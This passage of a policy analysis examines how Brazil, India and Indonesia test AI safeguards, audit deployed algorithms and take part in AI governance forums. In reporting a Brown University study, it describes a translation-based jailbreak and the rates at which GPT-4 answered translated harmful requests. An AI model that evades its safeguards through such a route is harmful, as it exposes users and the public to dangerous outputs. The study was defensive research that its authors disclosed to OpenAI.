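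Brazil's national AI plan sets aside less than 0.5% of its budget for oversight and governance, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. That is under 115 million of 23 billion reais. ANPD has started a pilot "sandbox" in which companies try out AI systems under its supervision, but participation is voluntary.

In late 2024 Singapore's media regulator brought together people from nine Asian countries, including India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Viet Nam, to test four models for cultural bias. All four, including Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama, were already public. The exercise is an inexpensive way for a country without an institute to contribute its knowledge, though Singapore chose the models and the method.

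### Do safeguards work equally well in every language?

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the network's best-known test of safeguards across languages, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) introduced at the Paris summit in February 2025. Kenya also contributed, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The test worked as follows:

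1. Researchers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks.
2. They put the prompts to two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2.
3. Another AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and human readers checked the answers too.
4. The researchers compared the results by language and type of harm, and compared the AI judge with the human readers.

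The languages included Telugu, Malay and Kiswahili, but not Hindi, Portuguese or Indonesian, though Malay is close enough to Indonesian to be a rough guide. Safeguards were slightly weaker on average outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. The AI judge disagreed with human readers often enough that the researchers advised against relying on it alone. This is a serious problem for a country with few trained testers, because AI judges are the obvious way to save on staff. The exercise was mainly meant to improve testing methods, and the network has no power to make Mistral or Google act on the results.

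The clearest numbers for Hindi come from a 2023 study at Brown University. Three researchers translated 520 harmful requests into several languages with Google Translate and gave them to GPT-4.

| Language | Requests that got a harmful answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 1% |
| Hindi | 34 | 7% |
| Bengali | 69 | 13% |
| Zulu | 276 | 53% |

An attacker who tried Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani in turn would have succeeded with 79% of the requests. These weaknesses also affect people who speak none of these languages, since anyone can use a translation program. Developers therefore have a reason to fix them everywhere, but they may not have the same reason to act when a model misjudges Indian etiquette.

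The Brown researchers told OpenAI about their findings before they published. Newer models refuse harmful requests much more reliably, and some developers now report refusal rates by language when they release a model. But developers were also strengthening their safeguards in general, so outsiders cannot tell how much the study contributed to these changes.

A low rate of harmful answers can also be misleading. A model that barely understands Zulu may give a useless reply, and a careless judge will count it as safe. Only a fluent reader can tell a refusal from a misunderstanding, which gives Kenyan or Indonesian testers an advantage over testers in London when they work in their own languages.

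### Who writes the International AI Safety Report?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, comes closest to a shared scientific account of frontier risks. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The report is separate from the network, though Galdon Clavell and Magaard treat it as the network's own. Brazil, India, Indonesia and Kenya are among the governments that have nominated experts to its advisory panel. Panel members comment on drafts, while Bengio and the writing team decide the final text.

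India's nominee, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, also chaired the committee that drafted India's AI governance guidelines. His two roles give Indian officials a direct link to the research, but they also suggest that India has few people for this work.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard complain that the 2025 edition and its updates gave no research directions for testing AI in the Global South. The complaint is partly unfair, because the report summarizes evidence and avoids recommending policy. But it can only summarize research that exists, so languages and countries that nobody has studied get little space, even if those countries have seats on the panel.

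### Audits that nobody has to publish

Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who work for the AI auditing organization Eticas, found fewer than twenty published independent audits of deployed AI from the past decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia. Latin America's public sector alone has 234 documented algorithms. Most of the audits concern ordinary prediction software, but they reveal obstacles that anyone testing a chatbot in a hospital or welfare office would also face.

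Access is one obstacle. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system that the Indian state of Telangana uses to match people's records, but could not get access and published its method and human rights findings instead. Outside testers can still learn something from a system's results, so Galdon Clavell and Magaard consider the "black box" largely a myth. Their argument is more convincing for a welfare system, whose decisions leave records, than for a frontier model's ability to write malware, which may not show until someone uses it.

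Another obstacle is that audit results may not be published. Between 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a Latin American government's model that scored 3.9 million children for risk. The model got 0.94 out of 1 for how well it ranked children, but at the threshold officials used, it missed about one in four of the children whom the state later separated from their families. It also gave higher risk scores to children with less educated parents and to those from poorer towns. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it.

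The Inter-American Development Bank paid for an audit of Robot Laura, a system that predicts which patients in Brazilian hospitals will deteriorate, and published the results in 2021. Among patients aged 18 to 39, the system's warnings were right for 68% of the men it flagged but only 39% of the women. The audit used 2,874 records from one hospital, so these figures may not hold elsewhere.

Procurement could give governments more control, because a buyer can require access to the model and publication of test results in the contract, before it pays. Galdon Clavell and Magaard see donors as the quickest route. They estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350–600 million spent each year on AI for development, and know of none that makes independent evaluation a condition of funding. They also worry about a $200 million partnership between Anthropic and the Gates Foundation,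 announced in May 2026, which will build services in poorer countries on one company's model and measure them with that company's benchmarks.

Their central claim is that money matters more than skills, because capacity grows once someone pays for it. As professional auditors, they would gain from such funding. Their evidence also comes mostly from projects that had both money and Eticas's experienced staff, so it cannot show which mattered more. Their claim that small teams can do useful work cheaply is better supported, since they found faults in all thirteen systems they assessed in Africa and Asia for a German development agency.

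### Does evidence make developers change their models?

The best-documented case of an audit changing commercial AI comes from the United States. In 2018 *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested face-analysis software on photographs of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. Microsoft's software misjudged the sex of 21% of the darker-skinned women. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test months later, the figure was 1.5%. The error rate for the same group fell by 18 percentage points for IBM and 30 for the Chinese company Face++.

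It helped that the researchers named the companies, published a test that others could repeat, and got wide press coverage in the companies' main markets. Indian researchers later adapted the method and found that commercial face and speech services performed much worse on Indian users than Western benchmarks suggested. They had the same kind of evidence, but Indian buyers have less influence over these companies than American buyers do.

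The nearest Indian example with a frontier model is Gemini's answer about Narendra Modi, but Google was responding to an angry minister rather than a test. In Buenos Aires, evidence had an effect because a court could act on it. Technical examinations ordered by the court showed that the city's facial recognition system had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on its list of fugitives, and the court ruled the system unconstitutional. Testing is therefore most useful to a government that can also refuse to buy a product or block it. For a country without that power, publicity in rich countries may be a more realistic option.

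### Whose priority is frontier risk?

Many people in these countries think that tests for biological weapons or loss of control address rich countries' worries. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) said that spreading the use of AI and managing its consequences were more urgent for India than existential risk, because India is not yet advancing the frontier. In Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026), the Indian technology executive Chetan Mangalwedhe argued that rules on models should be voluntary, with binding rules only for companies' use of AI in areas such as hiring and credit. Galdon Clavell and Magaard add that safety institutes examine future dangers while systems already in use decide who gets welfare. Rich countries have other regulators to catch these problems, but many poorer countries don't.

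A dangerous model can harm India even if India didn't build it. Business Standard's *Time to evaluate AI's risks to institutions amid growing strategic concerns* (2026) calls frontier AI a systemic risk to India's operations and its position in the world. Shrivastava cited Anthropic's Mythos and an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face as reasons for proper safeguards. Cyberattacks are the strongest example because they cross borders easily.

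Some Indian business leaders agree. Srikanth Velamakanni, who chairs the technology industry association Nasscom, called voluntary rules "woefully insufficient" in Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026). He wants binding transparency rules but also wants Indians to keep access to frontier models. Many Nasscom members earn money by installing foreign AI, so his position is weak evidence against the third prediction, that groups which gain from dependence defend it. Ganesh Gopalan, who runs the Indian AI company Gnani.ai, wants foreign models to follow the same rules as Indian ones, which is less surprising because he competes with them.

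India's budget gives little support to the claim that frontier safety diverts resources. The IndiaAI Mission allocates 0.2% of its money to its whole safety pillar, and most of the projects in the pillar's second round are about deepfakes and bias. A shortage of people is a more serious concern, but much of the work of testing for frontier risks overlaps with testing for everyday harms. The same Hindi speakers can check whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and whether it refuses to help with a bomb.

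Biology and advanced cyber tests need rare specialists and early access to models. India or Brazil would gain little by repeating work that Britain already does well, provided that Britain shares the results. They could add more by testing safeguards in their own languages and in the software that runs their hospitals, banks and power grids. Open-weight models are the easiest to start with, because India already has idle chips to run them on and needs nobody's permission.

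## What have their coalitions won in international forums?

Brazil, India and Indonesia have few means of testing frontier models, and a company can usually satisfy any one of their governments by changing a product for that country. Developing countries have more influence together because they hold most of the votes in the UN General Assembly. They have used the UN, BRICS, the G20 and a series of AI summits to demand a share of the world's computing power, a part in writing the rules, and models that work in their languages and suit their cultures. Many governments and some companies have accepted these demands in principle, but none of the resulting texts binds a frontier developer.

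### Who led each forum

| Forum | Who led it | Part of middle-income countries | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, 2023–25 | Britain, South Korea, France | Guests and signatories; India co-chaired Paris | None |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, 2026 | India | Host | None |
| G20, 2022–25 | Indonesia, India, Brazil, South Africa | Presidency four years in a row | None |
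| BRICS, 2025–26 | Brazil, then India | Chairs and most of the members | None |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | General Assembly | Most of the votes | The panel must report; states need not act |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | China | Brazil and Indonesia are founders | A treaty, not yet in full operation |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, 2024 | European states | Five Latin American states helped draft it | Binds states that ratify it |

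Britain devoted the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, mostly to catastrophic risks from frontier models. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria signed the declaration, but they had not chosen the subject. At the Paris summit in February 2025, France and India gave more attention to jobs, energy and public access, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement.

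India put development first when it hosted the 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. By March 2026, 92 countries had signed the summit's declaration, according to the South Centre, an intergovernmental organization of developing countries. The declaration opens with the belief that AI's promise is "best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity" (AI Impact Summit (2026)). The first of its seven themes is democratising AI resources, and the third is secure and trusted AI. Its principles are voluntary, according to *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) by CADE, a civil-society project unrelated to Brazil's competition authority.

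Brazil used its 2025 presidency of BRICS to push for governments to write AI rules together at the UN. BRICS leaders adopted a separate statement on AI in Rio de Janeiro that July (BRICS, 2025). They asked the UN to lead on global rules and warned that AI could otherwise widen the gap between rich and poor countries (Dias, 2026, *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit*). BRICS ministers repeated the commitment in a joint statement that September (BRICS, 2025).

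India, which chaired BRICS in 2026, kept that commitment but talked more about growth and access. In May the foreign ministers again promised to implement the Rio statement, according to NDTV (2026). The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* (2026) reported that they also wanted cooperation to make AI resources easier to obtain. In September the leaders said that AI offers immense opportunities for growth and sustainable development, according to Zhang's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026). BRICS cannot carry out much of the Rio statement itself, because the statement's main request was for the UN to act.

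At the G20 in 2024, Lula's government asked for digital inclusion and a real say for developing countries in AI governance. The G20's declarations are not binding, and its presidency passes each year to a new country, which can change the agenda. The United States, which boycotted South Africa's summit in 2025, holds the presidency in 2026.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in the negotiations. No African, South Asian or Southeast Asian state did. Sixteen countries had signed by July 2025, none of them from the Global Majority, although states outside Europe may join. Joining would give them little leverage over OpenAI or Google, because the convention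 mainly covers governments' own use of AI and lets each state decide how to deal with private companies.

China proposed WAICO in July 2025 as an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement a year later (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026), and it had 38 founding members by November. Its stated aims are international cooperation and AI that is beneficial, safe and fair (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). China was the first member to approve it, and the organization was still preparing to become fully operational (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

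### Shared compute

In January 2026, the G77, which represents more than 130 developing countries at the UN, raised its members' lack of digital infrastructure, connectivity and skills. The next month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a $3 billion Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. Governments at the New Delhi summit also took note of a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which is supposed to widen access to basic AI resources. Diplomats usually "take note" of a document when they do not want to commit to it.

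Guterres's fund would depend on voluntary contributions, and it would be small even if governments funded it fully. The South Centre cites data center construction costs in the Asia-Pacific region of $5 million to $6 million per megawatt at the lower end. At that price, the entire fund would build 500 to 600 megawatts, or about 4 megawatts for each G77 member, with nothing left for chips. Private investors put nearly a hundred times the size of the fund into American AI in 2025. The fund could do more good by paying for skills and local-language data, or for a few regional data centers that many countries share.

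Chinese president Xi Jinping has also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Spread evenly over the G77, that is seven or eight people per country per year. The demand for compute has so far produced only a proposal for a fund and a non-binding charter.

### A part in writing the rules

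Developing countries have made the most progress on representation. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set the terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which summarizes research, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States voted against, and 72 of the 193 member states did not vote.

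The panel elected Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chair alongside Yoshua Bengio. Its members serve three-year terms as individuals and don't represent their governments. They assess existing research on AI's opportunities and risks, but can't make a developer hand over data or change a model.

Estonia and El Salvador co-chaired the Dialogue, whose first session the UN scheduled for 6–7 July 2026 in Geneva. They proposed four groups of topics: AI's opportunities and effects, the gaps between countries, safe and trustworthy systems, and human rights and oversight. They were to write a summary themselves, so governments did not have to negotiate an agreed text. This makes it easier for rivals to attend, but no government has to promise anything.

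The next session will be in New York. The South Centre points out that visas and travel make both cities hard for many delegates to reach, and wants later sessions held in the Global South. It also wants future events on AI governance to set aside money and technical help so developing countries can take part. In September 2026, BRICS leaders made a broader request for the UN to employ more people from developing countries, including in senior posts (El Ciudadano, *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026*, 2026).

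### Languages and cultures

Frontier companies made promises on only one of the three demands, linguistic and cultural diversity. In New Delhi, frontier developers and Indian AI companies agreed to the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, promising to improve understanding of how people use AI, so that policymakers have better data, and to strengthen tests of how well models work across languages and cultures.

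These promises are useful, particularly for a regulator that lacks the staff to run its own tests. But a company can keep them by publishing test results without changing its model. A test of whether a model works well in Hindi may also miss differences in values, because the model could answer fluently and accurately and still give Indians more individualist advice than most of them would want.

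The companies are supposed to report their progress through channels such as the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, which is also voluntary. The G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include Brazil, India or Indonesia, launched that process in 2023. This gives some support to the fifth prediction, that the periphery adopts more rules than it writes. India obtained the promise but relied on a system that richer countries designed to check whether companies keep it.

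### Why Brazil and India split

Lula went to the New Delhi summit to argue for multilateralism, in which governments make rules together, preferably through the UN. When a few companies control the algorithms and infrastructure, he said, "we are not talking about innovation, but about domination". But the summit declaration mentions neither multilateralism nor the UN. The governments that signed it endorsed "multistakeholder engagement", which includes companies and other groups in the discussion alongside states. Lula eventually signed, though Dias cites a report that he was reluctant to.

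During the visit, Brazil and India still signed agreements on critical minerals and digital cooperation, including talks on language models, and set a target of $20 billion in trade over five years. They disagreed over how to deal with the United States and its companies. India joined the US-led Pax Silica agreement, while Brazil was not part of the talks.

Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil, who attended the summit, told Dias that Modi was pursuing an industrial policy built on minerals, chips, data centers and training, which also suited Washington. This is a reasonable choice for India because American companies are building data centers there, its IT firms earn money by installing American AI, and it has a border dispute with China, the other possible supplier. Brazil had been under a US trade investigation since July 2025 and had less to gain from staying quiet.

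Brazil's dealings with American technology companies were less defiant than Lula's speech. Lula met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in New Delhi and described his plans to attract data centers. Brazilian public bodies had spent more than $200 million on Google products in three and a half years. In a later webinar, a Brazilian official divided AI sovereignty into control over data, operations, technology and governance (Inter-American Dialogue, *AI in the Global South*). Brazil argues abroad for control over governance but buys much of its technology from American companies.

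This is close to what Wallerstein expected of semi-peripheral countries, which bargain for themselves first. So far India has gained little from its choice. Four months after the summit, the US government barred foreigners, including Indians, from using Anthropic's newest models for 18 days, and India later had to keep asking for a place in Project Glasswing.

Brazil and Indonesia then signed up to WAICO. Silva (2026), in *Brazil Joins China-Led AI Body WAICO as US Stays Out*, calls Brazil's membership a hedge between China and the United States. Indonesia had signed its trade agreement with the United States only five months earlier, so it was hedging too. Neither Xinhua nor AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) names India among the founders.

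Two reports from Fudan University describe these divisions more generally. Jiang (2026), in *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective*, lists unequal dependence on Western technology and different attitudes to the UN among the obstacles to cooperation within BRICS. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, sort countries by their capabilities and by what they want from AI governance. They group Brazil and India with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as countries that seek technological and regulatory autonomy. This classification helps explain why Brazil behaves differently from Fiji, but it can't explain why Brazil and India diverged in 2026, because it leaves out their relations with the United States and China.

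### Can swing states act as brokers?

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, is more hopeful about countries caught between the two powers. Tran calls them "technological swing states": countries with real technical and political capacity that are not firmly committed to either side and cannot impose rules on others. The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody, including the developers, can fully explain how a large AI model reaches its answers.
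2. The United States and China therefore cannot easily verify each other's claims about their systems.
3. Trust has to come from procedures such as audits, certificates and disclosure rules.
4. A country whose institutions both sides trust can provide these procedures, or find wording that both sides accept, and so gain influence over the rules.

Tran finds three versions of this strategy. South Korea delays and hedges. It used its importance in memory chips to win American waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their factories in China. Singapore works with different powers on different subjects and offers trusted certification and auditing. India practices "normative intermediation", Tran's term for changing how other governments define the problem. Tran's main example is the 2023 G20 summit, where India steered the discussion of AI toward development and inclusion.

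The New Delhi summit, held after Tran wrote, is better evidence of India's influence over the agenda, since 92 countries signed a declaration that put access to AI first. But the declaration does not show India brokering terms that neither the United States nor China would have offered alone, because neither had to give anything up to sign it. In 2023, G20 leaders reaffirmed AI principles that they had taken four years earlier from the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. India also weakened its claim to be a swing state when it joined Pax Silica.

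Brazil and Indonesia hedge much as South Korea does, but they lack South Korea's chips. Washington risked pushing an essential supplier toward Beijing if it treated Seoul too harshly. It has much less to fear from losing Brazil. Even South Korea's waivers were insecure, because the Trump administration signaled in mid-2025 that it might withdraw them. Following Singapore's route would require trusted testing institutions, and India and Brazil have spent very little on these.

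### Smaller coalitions and crises

Bella Wilkinson, a researcher at Chatham House, told a panel at the New Delhi summit that "Global consensus on how to govern AI is a no-go", but she thinks smaller groups of countries can still agree on particular issues (transcript in Digital Watch, *Smart Regulation Rightsizing Governance for the AI Revolution*, 2026). A group would first agree on an approach its members trust, then find a government to champion it and win support from companies, and finally take it to a larger forum. She suggested that arguments based on sovereignty and strategic autonomy would be most likely to attract countries with few resources, which could pool their computing power.

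One of Wilkinson's examples was the promise in New Delhi to collect anonymized data on how people use AI. India champions it, some companies support it, and the UN Dialogue would be an obvious next place for it. SEA-LION, the Southeast Asian language model, is another example of cooperation on a single issue, though Singapore pays for it. Pooled compute has made much less progress, and the African and Latin American governments that need it most have the least to contribute.

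Wilkinson also observed that governments in other fields have built coalitions during crises, even without shared values. The events of 2026 give this mixed support. Several governments acted against Grok within days, because each could block or investigate the service on its own. After the June order on Anthropic's models, governments mostly sought access for themselves. Only the US government and the company could grant it, and one country's success did not help the others. A crisis is more likely to unite governments when each has some power to act and none gains by leaving the others behind.

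Cai and Guan also expect loose cooperation on particular issues, such as affordable compute, open models and local-language data, and doubt that the Global South will soon form a third pole beside the United States and China. They think inclusion depends less on seats in international forums than on whether countries can evaluate models, regulate what they buy, build datasets and get computing power. Their center published the report for the Shanghai conference at which China launched WAICO, so its emphasis on practical help suits Chinese policy. The argument is still good, given how little those seats have yielded.

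### Regional strategies

Okolo and Raji have more confidence in countries' own strategies and in regional groups. They object that Global Majority governments are too often asked to sign agreements that others have already drafted. Their recommendations include regional centers of expertise in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta, funding for travel and research, and rotating leadership modeled on the G7 and G20.

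Regional groups have already produced several texts:

- **African Union, July 2024:** a continental strategy with its own categories of risk, including environmental damage and threats to African values.
- **ASEAN, February 2024:** a guide with principles close to the OECD's, three levels of risk and templates that companies can use to assess their systems.
- **Latin America and the Caribbean, October 2023:** the Santiago Declaration, which adopts all ten AI principles of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency.

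The African strategy is the clearest evidence here against the fifth prediction, because it starts from African problems such as pollution from mining and oil. The other two rely more on principles written elsewhere, although Latin American countries had a vote on UNESCO's. None of the three is binding. In April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members also endorsed an Africa Declaration on AI and a proposed $60 billion fund, which would be 20 times the size of the one Guterres wants.

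Helping to draft international agreements does not appear to be enough. Five Latin American states helped write the Council of Europe's convention, but none had signed it by July 2025. Four middle-income countries led the G20 in turn, and India wrote much of the agenda in New Delhi, but they did not obtain any binding duties on developers. Regional strategies are more promising as preparation for bargaining, because a government that already knows which risks matter to it and which tests it wants can make a more precise request when a company or a larger power is ready to negotiate.

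### The accord in Washington

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies made safety promises at an international summit in Seoul. The most important promises of 2026 came at the White House, where American companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. The accord is a set of voluntary commitments on frontier AI, and no other government was a party to it. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

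The accord addresses who checks the developers, which the summit declarations largely avoid. The developers' models serve people in Brazil, India and Indonesia as well as Americans, so better checks could benefit those countries too. But the three governments have no formal say in the standards and no right to see what the auditors find. The commitments are voluntary, like those made in New Delhi, although the US government can put pressure on these companies in ways no other government can, as it did with Anthropic in June.

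Other governments can still ask to see the audit results when they buy AI systems, and several ministries could agree on the same contract clause. They could also ask for the audits to include tests in Portuguese, Hindi and Indonesian, which would give the companies a way to keep the promise they made in New Delhi. These tests would be easiest to add before the January standards are final, and the next AI summit, in Geneva, comes after that.
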